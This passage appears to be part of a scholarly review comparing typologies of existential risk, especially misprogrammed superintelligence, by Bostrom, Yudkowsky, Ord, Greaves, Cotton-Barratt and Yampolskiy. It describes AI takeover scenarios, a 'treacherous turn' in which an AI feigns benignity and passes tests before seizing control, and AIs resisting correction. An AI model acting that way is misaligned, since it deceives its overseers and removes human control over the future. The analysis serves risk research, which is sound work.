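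The entry before it concerns an uploaded human mind rather than a programming error. In this scenario, scientists learn to upload human minds before anyone builds an AI of human ability. A successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills and values. It is easier to improve than a brain because it can run faster, use more computing power or have its design simplified. Once it is clever enough to improve itself, each improvement helps it find the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superintelligent while everyone else stays at roughly the human level. It can then stop others from uploading, and the world may come to reflect whatever one selfish person happened to want.

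The next entry, under the heading of a repressive totalitarian regime, includes a superintelligence that works exactly as its owners intend. Bostrom supposed that a small group might control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and use it to form a world government. If the machine appeared suddenly and was powerful enough, the future could reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". A reader who looked only for headings about AI would miss this scenario.

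These three shrieks could have the same final state, such as a world in which enhanced people do nothing for ever except praise one man. The man may have uploaded himself and enjoyed the attention. His followers may have controlled the first superintelligence and told it to honour him. Or the superintelligence's programmers may have made a mistake while trying to make it polite to its first user. The three causes call for different precautions. One could try to prevent the selfish upload's takeover by letting many people upload at once. Guarding against the followers would require some public control over whoever owns the machine. Neither precaution would help much against the programming mistake, which would require a better way of specifying goals.

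### The word "whimper" in note 11

Bostrom discussed a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back forever in note 11, which is attached to the entry for unforeseen crunches. He doubted whether this case "could count as a whimper". He added that the superintelligence would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity, because otherwise the case would be a shriek.

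"Whimper" looks like a slip for "crunch". A whimper can begin only after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, and this machine stops one from arising. The remark about the machine's limits also makes sense only for a crunch. If the machine is itself posthuman, then posthumanity has arrived and the case is a shriek, not a crunch. The condition would be backwards for a whimper, which requires posthumanity. The note also appears in the section on crunches, two sections before the one on whimpers.

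The same wording appears in the version Bostrom published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and in the later copies on his website, including the PDF, so it is not a copying error in one edition. Someone corrected other mistakes for the website. For example, the journal version gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as 2 kilotons, and the website gives about 16. The simplest explanation is that Bostrom wrote the wrong word and nobody noticed.

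Even with the right word, the case is awkward because the machine has to be clever enough to control humanity indefinitely, yet too limited to count as posthuman. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so it is hard to see what limits he had in mind. A stricter reading of "posthumanity" would avoid the difficulty. He defined posthuman beings as ones that people might become, and people do not become AIs that engineers have built from scratch. On that reading, the machine would not count as posthuman however clever it was, and a world in which it held humanity back would be a crunch.

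### Values lost through competition

In Bostrom's main whimper scenario, the harm comes from competition rather than bad programming. He set out the reasoning in an eleven-step appendix, which he offered as a suggestive story, not a proof. Human evolution is slow because people take many years to reproduce. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources, and could redesign themselves without waiting for competition to eliminate weaker designs. Competition among them would reward whatever was most productive, which might not be anything we value.

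Bostrom used "hobbyists" for those who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities. Play presumably evolved because it was useful to animals, but play, and even consciousness, may not always be useful. Suppose the hobbyists' wealth grows by 9 per cent a year, everyone else's grows by 10 per cent, and each group starts with half of the total. After 500 years the hobbyists are far richer than when they started, but they own only about 1 per cent of the total and so have almost no control over the future.

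For Bostrom, whether this decline is a whimper depends on how much potential is lost as the hobbyists' share shrinks. The example also assumes that their property is safe, but he doubted that anyone could enforce property rights almost perfectly over cosmic distances. Without such enforcement, more efficient competitors might take the hobbyists' property, and the hobbyists could die out. In a related argument, the economist Robin Hanson holds that a race to colonise space would favour those who put all their resources into sending out more colonising probes.

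A tax on the non-hobbyists could make the competition more even, but only if every society adopted it, since any society that refused would eventually outcompete the rest. Bostrom concluded that avoiding a whimper may require one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he called a "singleton". This could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He warned that although the whimper might take a very long time, it could be impossible to stop once the competition had begun.

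The remedy for this whimper therefore makes a shriek possible, because a single agent powerful enough to restrain competition everywhere can also impose its own goals everywhere. If those goals are faulty, the result is the flawed superintelligence that Bostrom lists among the shrieks, so it matters even more that the goals are programmed well. Bostrom also expected a well-programmed superintelligence to reduce several other risks, which is partly why he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology.

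### One entry for mistakes and none for malice

Bostrom lists deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs and nanotechnology accidents sixth. He lists superintelligence only once, for a mistake, and includes no bang in which someone orders a superintelligence to kill everyone.

Bostrom treated engineered diseases differently again, with one entry for both malice and accident. A tyrant, terrorist or "lunatic" might create a doomsday virus on purpose, or researchers might create one unintentionally. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice had recently produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

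Bostrom did not explain why his list of bangs has no entry for malicious use of AI. He may have thought that anyone able to choose a superintelligence's goals would rather rule the world than end it, which would fit with his listing the small ruling group among the shrieks. But he took suicidal regimes and lone psychopaths seriously when discussing nanotechnology, and one of them could presumably get control of a superintelligence too. The omission reflects how writers pictured AI in 2002 more than it reflects what people could do with it.

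Bostrom conceded that the line between accident and intent can blur, as when states deliberately keep nuclear arsenals that make accidental war possible. He thought armies might likewise adopt forms of nanotechnology that carried an unavoidable risk of serious accidents. He did not extend the argument to superintelligence, but it applies there too. A government that feared a rival might deliberately take the risk of switching on a machine without checking its goals, even though it did not intend any errors in them.

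Six years later, Bostrom and Ćirković grouped the chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* in a similar way. They put AI under risks from unintended consequences and nanotechnology under risks from hostile acts. They warned that the grouping was "for convenience only" and often fairly arbitrary. The number of deaths from an earthquake, for example, depends heavily on where and how people build, even though earthquakes seem to be a purely natural risk.

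### Robot wars and economic takeovers

In note 12, Bostrom considered it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate humanity in a conventional war. The idea was common in the mass media, and he cited Kevin Warwick's book *March of the Machines* (1997) as a defence of it. He attached the note to the shrieks, which is odd because extermination in a war would normally count as a bang.

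The note contains no argument, but a passage on psychology later in the paper suggests why Bostrom distrusted the story. He thought people might judge a scenario's plausibility by the films and novels they knew. A film about heroes fighting off robot warriors is more entertaining than one in which humanity dies suddenly and without warning. If people have this "good-story bias", they should raise their estimates of the likelihood of dull catastrophes and lower them for dramatic ones. A robot war may therefore be less likely than it feels, although a scenario that makes a good film can still happen.

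In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky applied Bostrom's categories to a contest of this sort. He described three kinds of metaphor that people use for an AI smarter than themselves, and he thought all of them unreliable. Some people picture the AI as a human genius, and others as a civilisation with technology from centuries in the future. Others say the AI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond wolves, which cannot understand how a gun works.

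If AIs resemble geniuses and there are many of them, one can imagine a conflict between an AI "tribe" and the human tribe. Yudkowsky wrote that if the AIs win a war and wipe out the humans, the catastrophe is a bang. If they instead dominate the world economically and gain effective control of the future, and their goals seem to us neither interesting nor worthwhile, it is "a Shriek, Whimper, or Crunch". He did not say how to choose among these three, but Bostrom's definitions distinguish them. The outcome is a crunch if people survive but never become posthuman, a shriek if some form of posthumanity arises but is narrow from the start, and a whimper if a good posthuman civilisation comes first and the AIs' goals gradually displace everything that made it good.

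The 2002 entries on misprogrammed machines involve a single superintelligence, which either takes over or is already powerful enough to do as it likes. Yudkowsky's example of economic takeover involves many AIs, which could win control through ordinary commerce. He thought neither version was likely, because he doubted that AI would advance all the way from an amoeba to a "village idiot" and then stop at human genius. He therefore used Bostrom's categories to describe a picture of AI that he considered misleading.

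### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky also divided the ways an attempt to build a friendly AI could go wrong into technical and philosophical failures. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its makers think it should because they have misunderstood their own code. In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so they would not benefit humanity even if they succeeded. He called the two categories informal and fuzzy, and one project could fail in both ways.

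Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to establish communism. He held that many of communism's first supporters were honest and intelligent people who could not yet learn from the Soviet Union. He separated their factual prediction, that communism would make people happier and richer and let them work less, from their value judgement that such a world would be better than the existing one. The prediction turned out to be wrong, and anyone who learned this could give up communism and keep the value.

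An AI whose fixed goal is communism would not abandon it on learning that it makes people miserable, because its makers programmed in the policy and left out the reason for it. Yudkowsky described this as programming means instead of ends, and thought people could make the same mistake with libertarianism or any other favourite system. He contrasted it with programmers' mistaken belief that the Sun orbits the Earth, which an AI that reasoned well from evidence could correct. A society can also abandon a bad policy after it has done terrible harm, but a superintelligence that had taken over might not allow a second attempt.

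Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is Hibbard's plan for machines that seek human happiness, which might end with a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces. To explain the fault, he told a story about US Army researchers who wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without, and trained the network on 100 of them. It classified the other 100 correctly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

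Yudkowsky acknowledged that the story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report of it, but engineers do have to guard against the fault it describes. In the story, the test failed to reveal the problem because the test photographs shared the accidental feature of the training photographs. An AI's makers would face a larger version of this difficulty, because they can test the machine only while it is weaker than they are.

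In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish the two.

The assumptions are compatible if one part of the machine does the reasoning and another recognises happiness. In the version of the plan that Yudkowsky quoted, relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then build the result into more intelligent machines as a fixed value. The intelligent part could know that a smiley face is not a person while the older, simpler part still counted it as happiness. Yudkowsky expected people to object that the AI would know what its makers had meant. He answered that the AI does not get to approve or reject its code, because "the code is the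 AI". Hibbard was right that engineers could train a much better recogniser than the one in the tank story. It is harder to tell whether any recogniser would remain accurate while a superintelligence searched for things that satisfied it, and an example about simple networks does not settle that question.

Yudkowsky's division does not match Bostrom's entries. If sincere believers control the first superintelligence and successfully program it with a mistaken ideology, Yudkowsky would call this a philosophical failure, while Bostrom would put it with totalitarian regimes among the shrieks. Strictly speaking, the machine would not be misprogrammed, since it has exactly the goals its makers intended. Bostrom's calculating machine could be either kind of failure. It would be a technical failure if its makers misunderstood their code and expected the machine to stop before it harmed anyone, and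 a philosophical one if they knowingly made it put mathematics above everything else without considering what that would mean for people.

### One faulty goal in all four categories

Suppose a superintelligence's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Its makers may have wanted a useful assistant and written bad code, or they may have belonged to a sect that worships pi. The four endings below differ only in what the superintelligence does with people.

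In the bang scenario, the superintelligence takes the Earth apart to build computers, and everyone dies within days. In the crunch scenario, described in note 11, it leaves people a reserve with the technology of 2002 and destroys any laboratory that might help them advance, so that they can never compete with it for materials. This scenario is a crunch only if the superintelligence does not count as posthuman.

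In the shriek, people are useful to the machine, so it gives them longer lives and much better minds but allows them to do nothing except mathematics. In the whimper, it at first leaves a rich and varied posthuman civilisation alone, except that it supplies each community with energy in proportion to the digits of pi that community calculates. Communities that spend time on music or friendship grow more slowly than the others, and after a very long time nobody is left who cares about anything except pi.

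Giving the machine a different goal before switching it on, or not building it, would prevent all four endings. The categories describe how much would be lost and how, but for this machine they do little to show how to prevent the loss.

The endings are not equally likely. People on a reserve use matter and energy that could go into more computers. If the machine's goal is to produce as many digits as possible and nobody can resist it, it has a reason to choose the bang. The other endings require some further reason for people to survive. They might be useful to the machine or too hard to remove, or its makers might have included a rule against killing them.

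Such a rule would be a partial success in programming, but it could change the catastrophe's category without preventing it. A machine that must keep people alive, but has no instruction about how they should live, might confine them forever, which would not necessarily be better than extinction. Bostrom thought that even a world shaped by a single selfish upload, which would at least start with human values, could in the worst case be "worse than worthless".

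## Typologies by final outcome, 2013 to 2020

Bostrom gave his four categories plainer names in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and based them on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", rather than on whether people become posthuman, as he had in 2002. Technological maturity means nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as anyone could feasibly achieve. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious, superintelligent artificial minds.

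Bostrom also defined "humanity" broadly enough that it might include such minds, so it is unclear whether a machine that killed every human being would have caused human extinction.

### The 2013 classes

Bostrom defined his new classes as follows:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
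- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

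Flawed realisation has two subtypes. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. An ephemeral realisation starts well, but the initial arrangement is unsustainable. Bostrom called a flaw dismal if it leaves only a small part of the possible value within reach, and irremediable if nobody could feasibly correct it later. Deciding that a future is flawed therefore takes a value judgement, as it did for the shrieks.

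He included subsequent ruination for completeness. He argued that people today can do nothing about it except reach maturity in a way that gives their successors good prospects. He also thought it might be very unlikely, since a mature civilisation would have many colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent advice. Hostile aliens might be the main danger.

The old and new categories match only roughly:

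| 2002 | Nearest class in 2013 | A case that does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Slow extinction had no place in 2002 and now counts as extinction |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | A society of enhanced people whose technology stops far short of the maximum was not a crunch but is now stagnation |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | A good start that is bound to decay was a whimper and is now a flawed realisation |
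| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | The sudden destruction of a mature civilisation was too quick for a whimper but is now ruination |

The whimpers changed most. Their main example in 2002 was competition among uploads and machines that gradually drives out everything we value. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, the result is an ephemeral realisation if the rivalry already exists when humanity reaches maturity and leads inevitably to decline, or a subsequent ruination if it arises later from some unlucky turn of events. The distinction is useful because people can still influence how a mature civilisation begins.

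The new criterion also changes the classification of a future in which people master every technology but choose to remain biologically as they are. Under the 2002 typology, this future was a crunch because they never become posthuman. Under the 2013 typology, it is an existential catastrophe only if it misses most of the value it could have had. Bostrom may well have thought it would miss most of that value, since he suggested that permanently ruling out any deep change in human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

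### Where a misprogrammed superintelligence falls

The 2013 classes do not list particular causes, so a reader has to work out where a misprogrammed superintelligence belongs. In the 2002 typology, a machine that takes the Earth apart because its only goal is to calculate digits of pi was clearly a bang. In 2013 it might be human extinction. But the machine may well reach technological maturity, and if it counts as part of humanity, then humanity has reached maturity and used it only to calculate digits of pi, which would be an unconsummated realisation.

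Bostrom's own example of unconsummated realisation is close to this one. Machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but its builders have made machines that lack consciousness. The resulting civilisation could be immensely rich and capable, but arguably there would be nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.

He didn't say that these machines had killed anyone or had the wrong goals. People might have copied their minds into computers one by one, each expecting to wake up there. The machines might then do exactly what their makers wanted, and the mistake would be a false belief about which machines are conscious. So the example covers some catastrophes that involve no misprogramming and that better control over the machines' goals would not have prevented.

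A superintelligence that keeps people on a reserve with the technology of 2002 is just as hard to classify. Humanity is stuck on a plateau if only the people count as humanity, but it has reached maturity in a deeply flawed way if the machine counts too. A superintelligence with a faulty goal might also run an excellent civilisation for a thousand years because people are useful to it, then stop when they no longer are. This would be an ephemeral realisation rather than a subsequent ruination, because the fault was there from the beginning.

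### Whether humanity survives in its machines

Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. He reasoned that if people evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable. In a note, he defined "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

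Suppose an AI kills every human being and then builds a civilisation. People built the AI on Earth, and it can develop language, science and technology. If it can also accumulate a culture, it meets every condition in the note, so humanity counts as having survived under Bostrom's definition.

If machines do not count as alive, then neither do uploads or the conscious artificial minds that Bostrom expected a mature civilisation to be able to create. A happy society descended from uploaded people would then count as extinct, which is the sort of conclusion his broad definition was meant to avoid.

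Bostrom didn't apply the definition consistently. When he considered the possibility that a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after human extinction, he still called the original event an extinction, even though the new species would be intelligent life from Earth. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes an earlier remark of his that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Its author prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants", which excludes a species that evolves independently. It is less clear whether the phrase includes AI, because a machine that people designed, and perhaps trained on their writing, is a descendant only in some senses.

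Whether the outcome is labelled extinction or flawed realisation changes what has to be shown. Bostrom counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would regard it as fairly benign, so an AI that causes extinction has caused an existential catastrophe by definition. If humanity survives in the AI, calling the outcome a flawed realisation requires showing that the AI's future is nearly worthless.

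*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes a case in which superintelligent beings destroy humanity without causing an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload makes many copies of itself. The copies think far faster than people, improve themselves until they are superintelligent, and destroy humanity because of their beliefs. They then settle the cosmos and live happily. The case falls outside the definition because intelligent life from Earth has not ended and its potential, as transhumanists measure it, has not shrunk.

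Torres called this the "Problem of Bad Extinction" and thought the result plainly wrong, since Bostrom himself wrote at length about how to stop our artificial successors from killing us. But defining existential risk as the end of *Homo sapiens* leads to a "Problem of Good Extinction". If people slowly evolved into a wiser, kinder and more intelligent species, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, but nobody would have reason to regret it.

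Torres tentatively proposed asking instead whether a catastrophe befalls the present population or any future population that we care about. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but it makes the classification depend on who "we" are, because people disagree about which successors to care about. The drawback is lessened by the fact that flawed realisation already required a value judgement.

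The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts the conclusion that Torres wanted to avoid, at least for some successors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first asks why losing humans in particular would be so bad from an impartial point of view. One reason is sentience, since humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other species. The other is intelligence, which has let people raise living standards enormously and might let them settle other planets. If another kind of being with both qualities, such as an AI that humans had made, replaced humanity, the change "need not be a catastrophe". Greaves therefore defines extinction as the premature end of intelligent and sentient Earth-originating life.

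The added word moves Bostrom's unconscious machines to another class. They are intelligent but not sentient, so if they have replaced all conscious life, extinction has occurred under this definition. Greaves notes in a footnote, crediting the philosopher Adam Bales, that a takeover by an unconscious AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create many other beings with good lives.

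The impartial point of view can seem monstrous here, because the AI has murdered billions of people. Greaves does not deny that this would be terrible, but "existential catastrophe" means a loss of value on the scale of humanity's whole future, and even the worst crime in history might not cause one. In principle, Greaves also counts a large enough loss of something other than welfare. But anyone who thinks human survival matters for its own sake, and not because of qualities a machine might share, will find the definition too permissive.

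Nobody could know in advance whether an AI that seized control would create a worthwhile civilisation. Definitions based on expected value deal better with this uncertainty. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their example was a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It would be strange to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so the takeover would not qualify if humanity later escaped. On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, and an escape would be a later event of the opposite kind, which they called a "eucatastrophe".

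The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose the future is worth 80 units on average while people remain in control, and a takeover leaves a 30 per cent chance of a machine civilisation worth 100 units and a 70 per cent chance of one worth nothing. The takeover reduces the expected value from 80 to 30, so it is an existential catastrophe even if the machines later flourish. Greaves also prefers a definition of this kind, but adds the condition that the loss is permanent. Such a definition can be used to identify the event to avoid without first deciding whether the machines belong to humanity, but not to determine which of Bostrom's classes the event falls into.

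In the ordinary case of a misprogrammed superintelligence, the dispute is mostly about labels. A universe full of machines calculating pi is worth little on any of these accounts, whether it is called extinction or flawed realisation. "No catastrophe" is a serious answer only if the machine's mistaken goals happen to produce conscious beings with good lives. The labels still affect any estimate of "extinction risk from AI", because someone who takes Bostrom's definition of humanity literally could leave out the best-known AI scenario.

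### Ord's outcomes and estimates

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorted existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). He divided dystopias by whether their inhabitants want them. Everyone might dislike the system but be unable to coordinate to change it, a small group might force it on the rest, or people might sincerely want a world that is much worse than it could be.

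Ord dropped technological maturity as the dividing line, which makes his scheme simpler to use. He kept a broad notion of humanity but changed the test for membership. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that humans matter to his definition because they can respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The machine that calculates pi does not respond to moral reasons, so if it kills everyone, extinction is the natural label. The uploaded extremists in Torres's story are harder to exclude from humanity. They have beliefs about how the world ought to be and may be open to moral argument, even if they evidently responded to it poorly.

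The survey of risks in Ord's book is organised by cause, not by outcome. One chapter covers natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Another covers nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage. A chapter on future risks deals with pandemics, unaligned AI and dystopian scenarios. Ord then gave his personal estimates of the chance that each cause would lead to an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

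| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

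On these figures, unaligned AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, and it accounts for more than half of the total risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are neither precise nor completely objective, and that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". The estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of a hundred, so AI could still rank higher even if they were quite wrong, but errors that large could erase the threefold difference between AI and engineered pandemics.

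Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI combines the chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century with the risk if it does. He took the overall view among experts to be that the chance was about even, so his estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such AI arrives. Someone who now considers its arrival nearly certain, but otherwise agrees with Ord, should put the total risk closer to 1 in 5 than to 1 in 10.

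Ord's figure of 1 in 10 covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. He thought that people might survive an AI takeover but permanently lose control of their future. His figure therefore does not conflict with the median of 5 per cent that participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave for extinction caused by superintelligent AI, even though it is twice as high. It is easy to misread as a chance of extinction alone, and *Extinction of the human species*, a later review of the subject, describes Ord's book as an analysis of risks of human extinction.

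In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new estimates. He repeated his earlier figures of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He said that he had rounded them heavily and that none had moved very far. He thought the risk had gone down for climate change and up for nuclear war. For pandemics and AI he saw many changes but no clear direction.

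His reasons for the mixed verdict on AI affect how to classify the risk. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned to win games against opponents, and it was unclear how anyone could teach them human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, trained on a vast amount of text about what people value. He said the difficulty was now "making them care" about ethics rather than giving them enough information about it.

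Ord also pointed out that language models were not inherently agents, so the classic scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which he had used in the book, did not directly apply to them. But he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. Developers have since done so, which makes his point much less reassuring now. He worried that a race among the largest technology companies would lead to riskier deployments, but thought it was good news that governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

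### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's paper, published in the same year as Ord's book, is about a single outcome, human extinction. They divided the path to it into three stages, each with a defence that might stop the disaster. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive for the species to recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then asked how a risk could get past each defence:

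| Stage | Classes of risk |
|---|---|
| Origin | Natural; started by a few people (unseen, accident, malicious); started by many people (latent, commons, conflict) |
| Scaling | Large from the start; leverage, with a few big steps; cascading, with many smaller steps |
| Endgame | Kills everyone directly (ubiquity, vector, agency); leaves survivors who cannot last (habitat, capability) |

A latent risk comes from something that many people do without knowing it is harmful, as when they burned fossil fuels for decades before anyone understood the effect on the climate. In a commons risk, people know about the harm but fail to act together to stop it. A ubiquity risk, such as a poison throughout the atmosphere, is present everywhere people could live. People carry a vector risk, such as a virus, with them. A habitat risk ruins the environment that survivors need, and a capability risk destroys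 some ability that their society needs.

The paper classifies its hostile AI as an unseen, leverage and agency risk, but a superintelligence could get different labels at every stage. If a terrorist builds it to attack humanity, its origin is malicious. If an entire industry builds it despite knowing the danger, because no company will stop alone, its origin looks more like a commons risk, although the people directly involved may be too few for that class. If it spreads gradually from one computer network to the next, it is a cascading risk, which would usually give people more opportunities to respond.

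At the endgame stage, the classification depends largely on the machine's goal. Agency risks require someone who deliberately tries to reach everybody. The machine that calculates pi uses up the planet people live on without trying to reach them, so it is closer to a habitat risk. Hibbard's machine, which was meant to make people happy, might try to reach everyone to do something that happens to be fatal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count such a case as an agency risk, because the attempt to reach everyone is deliberate even if the deaths are accidental.

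They expressed the chance of extinction from a given risk as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one of the three halves p, so it makes sense to spend money on whichever is easiest to halve. A large budget should usually be split among all three defences, because each gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. The exception is a defence that almost always fails. A large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they advised spending nothing on response and concentrating on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

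Resilience is the defence most likely to fail against a hostile superintelligence. If, for illustration, c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 95 per cent, the chance of extinction is about 4.8 per cent. Reducing c to 5 per cent or g to 25 per cent would halve that chance. To halve it through resilience, humanity would need a better-than-even chance of surviving a worldwide attack by something much cleverer than itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that isolated, permanently inhabited underground refuges might help against agency risks, but they also point out that a deliberate killer can anticipate its victims' survival plans. A refuge that would outlast an epidemic might therefore be of little use against a superintelligence looking for it.

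The three stages concern the survival of the human species, so the puzzle about humanity does not arise. An AI that kills every human has caused extinction, however well it does afterwards. But the scheme has no place for a superintelligence that keeps people alive and confines them forever, since the species would survive.

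## Typologies by cause, 2015 to 2020

From 2015, several writers on AI classified risks by how a system becomes dangerous and who or what makes it so, rather than by how the catastrophe ends. Knowing how a catastrophe ends does little to show how to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider where a risk starts, but their classes distinguish few of the ways an AI could go wrong because they have to cover everything from asteroids to epidemics.

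### Yampolskiy's grid

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous systems by when they acquire the dangerous property, before or after deployment, and by what causes it. Three of his causes are external: someone acts on purpose, someone makes a mistake, or something in the system's environment interferes. The fourth is internal, when the system modifies itself, and he labelled it "independently". Two stages and four causes make eight cells, with examples such as these:

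| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a medical AI's goal, so that it tries to cause as much cancer as possible |
| By mistake | The makers give the AI goals that disregard human safety | A user gives a badly thought-out command, and the AI obeys |
| Environment | People extract a complete AI from an alien radio signal, and it is hostile | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the AI friendly |
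| Independently | An AI that grows by improving itself starts to pursue its own goals | A superhuman AI strips out its built-in friendliness as an irrational bias |

A misprogrammed superintelligence belongs under mistakes before deployment. Yampolskiy put "goals misaligned with human values" there, and he thought design mistakes were probably the most discussed source of trouble with future AI. But he also listed misaligned goals under mistakes after deployment, because a fault can go unnoticed until the system is in use. That category also includes a question-answering machine that seizes computing power regardless of the consequences, which closely resembles Bostrom's machine that turned the solar system into a calculator. If the typology sorts systems by when they become dangerous, both machines belong in the earlier category, since their goals were faulty before anyone used them.

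The cell for early mistakes also includes some cases without an obvious mistake. Yampolskiy imagined an AI that the Islamic State correctly programs to enforce Sharia law, and another that Western engineers correctly program to enforce liberal democracy. Each might seem malevolent to the other side.

Yampolskiy was most worried about the first row, which covers the malicious use of AI that Bostrom had left out of his list of bangs. He argued that a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault, so a deliberately malevolent AI would be the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. He also thought sceptics would find this danger harder to dismiss, because they couldn't object, as they can with accidental flaws, that the flaw depends on how engineers build the system and may never appear.

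The first argument shows how bad such an AI could be, but not that malice is a more likely cause than error. A malicious maker may also need to get the goals right. Someone who only wants destruction has an easy task, but someone who wants an AI to conquer a country and then hand it over can misspecify that goal just as a well-meaning programmer can.

### "By mistake" and "independently"

Suppose engineers build an AI research assistant that ends up working only on pi. Yampolskiy's definitions put this under "by mistake" if the engineers wrote its goal badly from the start, and under "independently" if they wrote the goal well but let the machine rewrite its own code until the goal was lost. Checking the original goal would reveal the first fault but not the second, which calls for some assurance that the goal survives every revision.

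But the engineers made a mistake in the second case too, by building a machine that could lose its goal while rewriting itself, so "independently" is better understood as one kind of mistake than as an alternative to it. Yampolskiy recognised this kind of mistake when he included the failure to make a system cooperate with later corrections among design errors. He expected a system to resist corrections unless its makers had built it to be friendly, correctable and stable while it improved itself.

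Some of Yampolskiy's own examples are also hard to place. His "independently" category includes an AI that pretends to be benign for years, passes every test and then takes over, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". This AI need not have modified itself. If it already had the wrong goal when its makers released it, the cause was an early mistake that the AI concealed. The category also includes IBM's Watson, which swore after learning from bad data, although someone had to give it the data.

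Machine learning makes the distinction even harder to draw. Nobody wrote a faulty goal for the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place, but the agent did not rewrite itself either. People designed the training procedure that changed it, so on a strict reading this counts as a mistake. The "independently" row fits the self-rewriting programs people imagined around 2000 much better than it fits the neural networks developers now train.

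Yampolskiy conceded that most of the problems could appear in several categories, and said he had put each where it was most likely to occur. He also found the line between before and after deployment "very blurry" for an AI that improves itself. The grid therefore does not put each case in exactly one class. Critch and Russell add that it does not cover every case, because it assumes that an AI's creators share one intention. If several companies build AIs for different purposes and the harm comes from how the AIs interact, there may be no single intention to classify. Yampolskiy noticed that a group of AIs could be dangerous even if each was safe alone, but his grid had no row for this case, and he listed it under "independently".

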